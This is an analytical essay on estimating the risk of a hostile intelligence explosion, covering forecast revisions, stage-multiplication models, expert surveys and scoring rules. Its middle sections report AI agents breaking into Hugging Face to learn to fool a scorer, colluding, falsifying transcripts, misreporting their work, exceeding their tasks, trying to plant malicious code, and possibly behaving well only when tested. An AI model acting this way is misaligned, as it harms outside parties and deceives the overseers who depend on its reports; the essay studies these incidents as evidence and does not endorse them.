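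The test needs changes in probability, which can't be calculated from median dates alone. A forecaster's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher might move from 2030 to 2027, as Lifland's did. If the probability of arrival by a given year was rising by 5 percentage points a year around those dates, the shift changes that probability by about 15 points, and the movement, which is the square of that change, is 0.02. If it was rising by 15 points a year, the change is about 45 points and the movement is 0.20.

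A coherent forecaster's median date can also drift in a predictable direction. With a constant hazard of 10% a year, the median is always about six and a half years away. Each year has a 90% chance of passing without the event, and if it does, the median moves a year later. The probability that the event will happen by a given date still follows the rule, because the likely small falls balance the unlikely jump to 100%.

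The published medians also refer to different milestones. The April figures are for an Automated Coder, while Lifland's November figure is for a Superhuman AI Researcher and assumes no deliberate slowdown. The test measures responses to new information, but the December revision came mostly from improvements to the group's model. Three successive moves towards earlier dates don't prove a bias either, because if moves in both directions were equally likely, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time.

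A fair test would need the forecasters' probabilities for many events whose outcomes are now known, with the same events forecast at every revision under the same assumptions. The 35% to 65% for a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 is the kind of forecast such a test needs, and we will know the outcome by the end of 2027.

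## Whether evidence can say that an explosion would be hostile

AI research can speed up whether or not the systems doing it are obedient. The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic is about as probable either way, so its likelihood ratio for hostility is close to 1. It may raise a reader's credence in an explosion, but it is no reason to change the estimate for hostility, the third factor in the risk. That factor depends on what AI systems aim at and whether people could stop them.

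The speed of AI progress affects whether people could stop hostile AI systems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare the time between important changes in AI capability with the time people need to assess each change and respond. If changes come every two months and a response takes four months, safeguards can fall behind. Control may still be adequate, because existing restrictions may already cover the new abilities, and a company can delay deployment. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish a system's capability to do something dangerous from its propensity to do it. Time horizons and capability indices measure only capability.

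### The incidents of 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were in contact with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks because of flaws in the test. The agents' recorded reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer, not to steal answers, and that they recognised the attack was outside their assignment.

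In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Another investigator, Ajeya Cotra, was more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is comparing severity, not estimating a probability. She points to the number of agents, the ambition of their joint projects and the willingness of some to risk failing their own task to get information for the group. A commenter on her post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so.

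The breach barely helps decide between these interpretations, because we would expect it under either one. It is strong evidence that current training doesn't reliably make agents respect the limits of an assignment. The commenter's explanation isn't reassuring either, because an agent can be hostile without malice. If it pursues a score past every limit, it comes into conflict with people as soon as they stand in its way.

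METR, Greenblatt and Cotra drew on the same investigation, so their accounts count as one piece of evidence. The investigation covered one week in July and about 1,300 transcripts, and METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to make an agent both push through obstacles and stay within its permitted scope. So a more capable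 model was less obedient, which is worrying evidence about aims. The evidence about control is more encouraging, because people noticed the problem and held the model back.

Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". Misalignment means a system's aims differ from those its developers intended. A low rating can reflect a model's limited abilities as well as its good behaviour, and a much stronger successor could share only the good behaviour.

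### Ten runs in 122

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs (about 8%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

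Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent and had the same underlying rate p, a standard 95% interval would contain every p that satisfies

|10/122 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/122)

The right-hand side is the largest gap between the observed and true rates that chance would usually produce. Solving for p gives a range of about 4.5% to 14%.

Splitting the runs by model changes the result considerably:

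| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5–14% |

The 8% is an average over models that probably behave differently, and AISI had other reasons for choosing how many runs each model did. If Mythos 5 had done all 122 runs and kept the rate from its own runs, about 26 would have included unsanctioned action.

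The runs weren't independent either. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left. If the 122 runs were only as informative as 40 independent ones, the interval would widen to roughly 3% to 21%.

AISI also tested the agents under unusual conditions. It gave them open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although other agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed. The 8% is therefore how often this mixture of models went beyond its assignment under these conditions, and AISI says it cannot yet estimate how often AI agents do so in ordinary use.

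### Carrying the frequency over to stronger systems

Applying the 8% to the systems in an intelligence explosion assumes that they would have the same propensity as the models AISI tested. But companies will train those systems differently, which could raise or lower the propensity. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that obedience can get worse as capability improves, though one pair of models is too few to establish a trend. Developers also now know about this fault and can train against it.

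The situations would have to be similar too. An agent with a nearly impossible task and an open internet connection has more reason and more opportunity to break the rules than one with a solvable task and restricted access. AI systems that design their successors might have hard tasks and wide access to a company's computers, which could make their conditions more like AISI's than like ordinary use. But they could also be monitored much more closely than in AISI's setup.

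The largest step is from unsanctioned action to taking control. AISI's agents were trying to solve the challenge they had been set, and none tried to break out of its test environment or attack its other systems. Suppose future systems carry out ten million runs with unsanctioned action in 8% of them, and one such run in a million leads to a permanent loss of control. The expected number of disasters is 0.8, and if the runs are independent, the chance of at least one is about 55%. If only one in a billion leads to a loss of control, the chance is less than 0.1%. Both calculations use the 8% that AISI measured. The answer depends almost entirely on how often unsanctioned action leads to a loss of control, for which nobody has any data.

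That number depends partly on how well people can detect and stop what the systems do. AISI's security team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' behaviour had begun three days before the alert. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A more capable system might be harder for a reviewer to catch. If thousands of systems cooperated, as the agents did in the Hugging Face attack, the runs would not be independent.

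### When good behaviour is weak evidence

If bad behaviour in tests counts as evidence of hostility, good behaviour should count as evidence against it, but a system with hostile aims could behave well because it recognises the test. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for what happens when such a system becomes strong enough to win and switches to open conflict.

Good behaviour in tests is very weak evidence that a system's aims are compatible with people's interests if a system with conflicting aims would recognise most tests and behave well in them. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that a system's aims conflict with people's interests. A system with such aims misbehaves in half of tests, while one without them misbehaves by accident in 5%. A test without misbehaviour then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 divided by 0.95, which lowers the reader's estimate from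 20% to about 12%. If a system with conflicting aims can instead recognise four tests in five and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 10% of tests. The ratio is then 0.9 divided by 0.95, and the estimate falls only to about 19%.

The philosopher John Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, objects to this kind of reasoning. Sceptical theists say that God may allow terrible suffering for reasons people cannot grasp, which means that no amount of suffering could count against God's goodness. Similarly, if a dangerous AI system might always have hidden reasons for seeming safe, no amount of safe behaviour could count against the danger. Danaher thinks this could either reduce the doomsayers' position to absurdity or give people another reason to join them.

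The objection is partly right. Tests that cannot distinguish the hypotheses should leave the reader's credence in hostile AI unchanged, so someone whose credence is high cannot claim that the tests support it. But the same is true of someone whose credence is low. A thousand clean tests of a system that can recognise tests provide very little evidence that it is not hostile.

One reply is that the treacherous turn hypothesis can be tested on weaker systems, because hiding takes skill and systems too weak to hide reliably should sometimes try and fail. If several generations of increasingly capable models had shown no sign of deception, that would have been evidence against the hypothesis. Instead, GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work, and METR found agents trying to falsify their own transcripts. These observations favour the hypothesis only modestly, because the agents METR studied were trying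 to fool an automatic scorer, and systems that had merely learned to chase high scores would do the same.

Another reply is that researchers have evidence besides outward behaviour. METR learned the agents' motive by reading their recorded reasoning. But such records are imperfect evidence too, since about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified entries. Although the falsified entries it saw were small tests, the motive was so clear partly because the agents had made little effort to hide it from people.

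A system that recognises a test can also seem more hostile than it would be outside the test, because it might attack people it believes are imaginary but leave real people alone. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were acting on the real world, or how far they believed the scenario was fictional.

Cotra worries that the useful evidence may not last, because later systems could be better at hiding what they have done. In late August she expected that within six months the leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden, unauthorised group of AI agents running inside an AI company. Her forecast is about what the agents could do. To learn what they tend to do, researchers would need tests that the systems cannot tell from real work. If the systems behaved well in those tests, anyone who took the 2026 incidents as evidence of hostility would have to lower their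 estimate of it.

### Multiplying the stages

Because there is so little direct evidence, several writers have divided the path to an intelligence explosion into stages, estimated the probability of each and multiplied the estimates. *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen, uses three stages: computers reach human-level intelligence within 100 years, they then rapidly increase their own intelligence, and this transforms the world beyond recognition. He argues that a reasonable person could give each of the first two stages anything from 10% to 90% and the third 20% to 90%, because a more extreme figure would require insight that nobody has. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.2%, and the highest just over 70%. For people with more moderate opinions, he finds a range of about 1% to 50%.

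Nielsen's singularity need not be hostile. Adding hostility as a fourth stage, also with a probability of 10% to 90%, would give a range of 0.02% to 66%. The range is this wide mainly because no one knows much about each stage.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more detailed estimate in 2021. He argued that control over resources could help an AI system achieve many different objectives, so a capable system whose objectives conflict with people's might seek power. He assigned probabilities to six premises: that people can build such systems by 2070, that they have strong incentives to do so, that safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power on a large scale, that this grows until it permanently disempowers humanity, and that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the probabilities gave about 5%.

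Carlsmith later raised his estimate to about 10%. Alex Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, could not find out which of the six probabilities had changed. Without knowing which one changed, a reader can't check the revision against evidence, because doubling any of the six would double the result.

Bates adapted Carlsmith's stages for a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, who assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, had been invented. Each stage assumes that the ones above it have happened:

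| Stage | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Safe systems much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| The damage grows into permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
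| All six multiplied | 18.7% |

The third stage separates AI systems that are out of control from those that people misuse, so the survey's result corresponds more closely to the hostility factor than Carlsmith's does, although it doesn't assume an intelligence explosion. When Bates asked the same people directly for the overall probability, their average was 23.2%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

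A commenter on Nielsen's essay pointed out that adding stages lowers the final estimate. If Nielsen had split his last stage in two and given each half 20% to 90%, the combined range for that stage would have fallen from 20–90% to 4–81%, although nothing about the world had changed. Nielsen replied that splitting a stage cannot change its probability, because the probabilities of the two parts must multiply to the original value. This is true of coherent probabilities, but people who judge each stage separately tend to avoid answers near 100%, so the product shrinks as they add stages. Critics of such estimates call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

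People also forget how much they would learn about later stages from seeing earlier ones happen. Suppose AI systems are equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of three stages towards catastrophe has a 90% chance if they are hard to control and a 10% chance if they are easy. Someone who considers each stage alone gives it 50%, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But if the first stage happens, AI systems are probably hard to control, so the second stage now has an 82% chance. If that happens too, the third has an 89% chance. The correct product is about 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

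The objection identifies mistakes in the inputs, but multiplication remains valid. A careful forecaster can judge each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, allow some to be nearly certain, add the probability of routes that bypass a stage, and compare the product with a direct estimate. Bates's respondents did fairly well by this standard. They gave one stage a probability of 97.2%, and their product was only a little below their direct estimate. The 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert had a larger gap, with a product of 29.6% and a direct estimate of 39.1%.

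It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overestimate the risk by listing many routes to catastrophe. Someone who lists ten independent routes and gives each only a 10% chance gets a total of about 65%. The number of stages or routes that someone can list is not in itself evidence about the risk.

### Why Bates arrived at 1.6%

Bates's headline figure is much lower than either survey average. He argues that "means are misleading" when people are unsure of each stage by orders of magnitude. He combined the survey answers into many simulated forecasts, each representing a possible world, and concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. Catastrophe requires every stage to happen, so a single very improbable stage makes a world safe. If each of six stages independently has a 20% chance of being very improbable, 74% of worlds contain at least one such stage.

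This effect depends on the stages varying separately. If one underlying fact, such as how hard AI is to control, made all six stages improbable together, only 20% of worlds would be safe in this way. Bates acknowledges that his results hold only under quite specific assumptions about the structure of the problem.

The 1.6% also depends on how Bates averaged the simulated forecasts. He used the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the odds from n forecasts and takes the nth root. If two worlds are equally likely, one with a 50% risk and the other with a 0.1% risk, the ordinary average is about 25%, while the geometric method gives about 3%. A person who can't tell which world is real should use 25%, because catastrophe would follow in about a quarter of such cases. For the same reason, the ordinary average of Bates's simulated forecasts, about 9.7%, is a better measure of how strongly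 to believe that catastrophe will happen.

Bates's point about means is still useful, because an average of 25% describes neither of the two worlds in the example, and evidence about which one is real could raise the estimate to 50% or lower it almost to zero. He thinks the best early clue is how easy it is to give AI systems the right aims. The 2026 incidents are evidence about this, so they could reasonably change an estimate more than another measurement of speed would.

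### What a probability model would need

Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of catastrophe, but they describe what a model would need to justify one. It would have to define the event and the period it covers, specify how people deploy AI systems, and treat different causes separately. For example, autonomy matters a great deal if the systems act on conflicting aims, but much less if people misuse them.

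The model would need to count gradual outcomes as well as sudden ones. If C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe and E is a permanent loss such as extinction or disempowerment, then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here Q is the chance of avoiding every such permanent loss after a catastrophe. For illustration, if P(C) is 10% and Q is 90%, the first term is 10% × (1 − 90%) = 1%. If people have a further 2% chance of losing control gradually, without a catastrophe, the total is 3%, and a model that included only catastrophes would miss two-thirds of it. A hostile intelligence explosion is a narrower event still, so both terms would have to exclude misuse and slower routes to losing control.

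No experiment can measure P(E), but researchers can measure some of the steps before E. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring three probabilities: that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, that they stop it once they detect it, and that essential functions survive or recover after a specified disruption. Each measurement requires a defined set of tasks, a description of how the system is deployed, a period of observation and a criterion for success. Researchers would also have to count false alarms and the cases in which nobody had a chance to intervene.

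AISI's incident is one observation of this kind, but estimating a detection rate requires many, including staged attempts in which the testers know what the monitors should have caught. Even a well-measured rate might not generalize, because people who reliably stop today's agents may not stop more capable ones, and recovery from a local incident is weak evidence about recovery from a global one. Measurements at several levels of capability would at least show whether detection was getting better or worse as the systems improved.

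## What expert probabilities of AI catastrophe are worth

No experiment can measure the chance that people permanently lose control to AI, so most probabilities in public debate come from expert judgment. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Surveys of AI researchers have produced similar figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on any of these estimates.

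### The main surveys and their questions

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. It published its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The researchers had answered in December 2024, so their answers reflect neither the incidents of 2026 nor METR's study of Anthropic. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and that about 10% replied. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean was 18.3%. A quarter of respondents gave about 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

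The median rose from 5% to 10% in a year, but opinion changed less than that suggests. Across three versions of the question in the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, from 16.2%.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in late 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. FRI found that few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. In a follow-up study,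 FRI traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

Few surveys have asked about an intelligence explosion. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked a related question in a poll of 170 specialists in 2012 and 2013. They told respondents to assume that AI would one day do most jobs at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and a 75% chance within 30 years. A jump within two years would resemble an intelligence explosion, but respondents could expect one without believing that AI itself would cause it.

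In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29% of them put the chance above 60%, and half put it at 40% or lower.

The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI systems that help build better versions of themselves with little human involvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26% thought such systems already existed, and about 30% found it very plausible that one would be a major risk to humanity within five years. The second result comes closest to measuring opinion on a hostile intelligence explosion, but the sample is small and "very plausible" is not a probability.

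| Subject | Who answered, and when | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 170 specialists, 2012–13 | AI far beyond humans within 2 years of human-level AI | Median 10% |
| Explosion | AI researchers, 2016 | The explosion argument is broadly correct | 29% of respondents gave it over 60% |
| Explosion | 103 researchers, October 2026 | Self-improving AI already exists | 26% agreed |
| General AI | AI researchers, December 2024 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2042 |
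| Catastrophe | 170 specialists, 2012–13 | Human-level AI leads to existential catastrophe | Mean 18% |
| Catastrophe | AI researchers, 2016 | Human-level AI has an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | Median 5% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Medians 3% and 0.38% |
| Catastrophe | AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
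| Catastrophe | AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

None of these answers is a probability of a hostile intelligence explosion. The catastrophe questions are broader because they also cover misuse and slow loss of control.

The blog Slate Star Codex tried to combine the 2016 answers. About half the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to AI surpassing humans within ten years, about 40% thought the explosion argument was probably right, and 70% thought Stuart Russell's argument that highly advanced AI could have dangerous goals described a real problem. Multiplying these figures gives 14%. If the three opinions are unrelated, 14% estimates the share of researchers who hold all three, not the probability that they are right.

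### How wording changes the answers

The researchers surveyed in 2016 also estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2062. For a nearly equivalent question, when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2139. Slate Star Codex concludes that it is hard to argue that AI experts have a strong opinion on the matter. Researchers also expected it to take about 80 years to automate AI research, but only about 45 to automate every task, which includes AI research.

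The gap persisted in the December 2024 survey, where the combined forecast reached 50% in 2042 for tasks and in 2098 for occupations. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts cannot fully explain the difference. An estimate of when AI will automate AI research could therefore be wrong by decades just because of the question's wording.

Wording can affect answers about extinction even more. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a test FRI ran on college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%. FRI then showed them examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

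titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. The lightning example may have pulled the answers down. But percentages may also have pulled the earlier answers up, because people rarely use percentages far below 1. The experiment does not show which answer is closer to the truth, and experts might be harder to sway than the public.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends its results by noting that four extinction questions with different wording gave similar answers in 2023. The median was 10% for one and 5% for the others. This is good evidence that researchers didn't misread one particular question, but weaker evidence against anchoring, because the questions varied the event and the period rather than the answer format.

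Forecasts also depend on what forecasters assume others will do about the danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 risks for 2025 to 2030. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. That number fell to five when they assumed people would take pragmatic precautions. The AI Impacts question about extinction specifies neither assumption, so two researchers who agree about how dangerous AI is could answer it differently if only one of them expects governments to step in.

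Even when a survey question is careful, a report can misstate what the answer means. FRI asked its expert panel what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which FRI's report presented as the probability of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI corrected the wording after criticism, including from titotal.

### Who answers

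*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the sample matters. People at a Harvard University event answered nearly the same question about extinction and disempowerment as the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, but small changes to the question and the two years between the surveys may also have contributed to the difference.

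Müller and Bostrom found a similar pattern among specialists. People from conferences on artificial general intelligence gave existential catastrophe a mean probability of 24%, while the most-cited AI authors gave it 8%. The conference group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, so it strongly influenced the overall figure of 18%.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most samples lean towards high estimates. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and many hobby forecasters already worry about existential risk. Interviews with AI company staff are even more selective. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, used its own contacts to find people for an interview series. In it, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who used to work there, put it at about half. Palisade says the sample is not representative,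 according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

With a response rate of 10%, the survey's average could be heavily biased. If the researchers who replied to AI Impacts averaged 18% and those who didn't would have averaged 3%, the mean for everyone invited would be 4.5%. AI Impacts looked for this bias in its 2023 survey and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, but worried people within each group could still have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts also thinks its latest survey included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less, and this could bias the result in either direction.

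### The missing reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, an accepted theory or a record of good judgment, and that forecasters of AI extinction have none of these. Better samples and clearer questions would not resolve their objection.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, the driver's reference class. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

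The choice of reference class can determine the estimate. Suppose a forecaster applies Laplace's rule to ten major technologies, none of which ended human control. The rule gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of doing so, or about 8%. A forecaster who counts 1,000 inventions instead gets about 0.1%. Both calculations are correct, and no data show which class advanced AI belongs in.

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus when she replied to the essay, points out that nuclear escalation has no clear reference class either, yet people have to reason about it. She also cites Metaculus's forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. The site's forecasters together gave it a 34% probability in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion, while well-known publications were still running articles that said it wouldn't happen. They succeeded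 in forecasting an unusual event, but they could watch an army assemble and they learned the answer within months.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that every event is unique to some degree. Their objection is convincing for extinction and for a hostile intelligence explosion as a whole, but it doesn't apply equally to all three factors in the risk. Estimates of the returns to research draw on past progress in computer chess, computer vision and language models, which resembles future AI research far more than past extinctions of species resemble a loss of control of AI. The closest cases for hostility are the incidents of 2026, but none involved a system powerful enough to take control.

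### The missing theory

People can estimate the probability of something that has never happened to them if they have a reliable theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of huge ones. Scientists have used data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor consider asteroid risk a special case because an asteroid is a purely physical system.

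titotal shows how badly extrapolation can do without a good theory, even with plenty of data. Researchers studied more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that the number of deaths followed a power law, which means that the chance of an attack killing at least x people falls in proportion to x raised to a fixed negative power. titotal extended the curve to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years, a figure he tells readers not to take seriously.

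The data cover attacks that differ in size by three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers another seven. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and across seven orders of magnitude that difference changes the result by a factor of about 30 billion. Data on deaths caused by AI would be even less useful, because they are far scarcer and concern today's systems.

Growth models provide part of a theory of an intelligence explosion, but they don't cover whether the AI would be hostile, so Narayanan and Kapoor's premise holds for a hostile intelligence explosion as a whole.

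People sometimes avoid very low probabilities because they have no theory to base them on. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because 1% would seem overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's answer is 700 times too high. Michael Nielsen's rule of giving each stage at least 10% could produce the same mistake. Ignorance does not justify a very low number either, since someone who knows nothing about volcanoes could just as easily give a likely eruption far too low a probability.

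### Scoring forecasts of rare events

A forecaster with no past cases or theory to support an estimate can still point to a good record. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Hubinger's estimate does badly by that standard, because humanity's survival would not refute it and nobody would be left to check it after extinction. The only record available is therefore the forecaster's record on other questions.

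Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting ordinary events carries over to AI catastrophe. An excellent record of calling elections would not make a forecaster more believable when predicting, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. They also argue that ordinary scoring methods barely penalize forecasters who exaggerate rare risks. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives 1% to an event whose true probability is one in a million, the penalty is usually only 0.01 squared, or 0.0001.

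In one thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same, except when the true probability is below 1%, when they say 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better Brier score. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more, it would take about a hundred million.

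These numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which makes their scores noisy. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the rarest events, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough with either score. In fields with many rare events, researchers can also detect exaggerated risks by looking at those events alone. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and those forecasts are right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of the events happens. But nobody has 300 cases that resemble losing control to AI, so it remains doubtful whether forecasting skill carries over to that risk.

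Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster should prefer the higher end of a range. In a footnote, they specify that the best answer is the mean of the range. Someone who thinks that 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right should then answer about 0.5%. This is also the probability that person should assign to the event, so the rule introduces no bias in this case.

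### Whether unreliable numbers are still useful

A commenter on the essay objects that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. People who cannot estimate a risk will also struggle to say what would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That argument is about how governments should act without reliable numbers, and a person can accept it without thinking that the risk is low.

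Hickman argues that a phrase such as "very unlikely" is still a forecast, and that people understand it in very different ways. Numbers also let two people say beforehand how far an event would change their minds. In her example, a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happens, the sceptic raises the extinction estimate to one in a thousand.

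That is a thousandfold increase, but Bayes' rule allows at most a hundredfold increase after an event with a 1% probability. The sceptic must have underestimated the probability of the attack, started with too low a probability of extinction, or overreacted to the attack. Nobody could have found the inconsistency if the sceptic had used only words, going from "extremely unlikely" to "unlikely". This supports Hickman's view that numbers are useful for checking someone's reasoning, although consistent numbers can still be far from the truth.

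### What recent track records show

Narayanan and Kapoor do think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, because people can check them and learn who is good at making them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

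In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of about four hours. Even if that figure is rough, it suggests that progress the panelists expected to take eight months had taken less than one.

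Other forecasts show the same tendency. AI Impacts' date for AI that can do every task was 2061 in its later calculation for the 2016 survey, 2059 in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Even forecasters with short timelines found AI's contribution to the recent acceleration "very unexpected", as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

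These misses are correlated. If AI progresses faster than expected, nearly every forecast about it will be too slow, so 20 such misses may be little more evidence than one. The misses are still a reason to trust sceptical forecasts of AI capability less, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on whether people can control AI.

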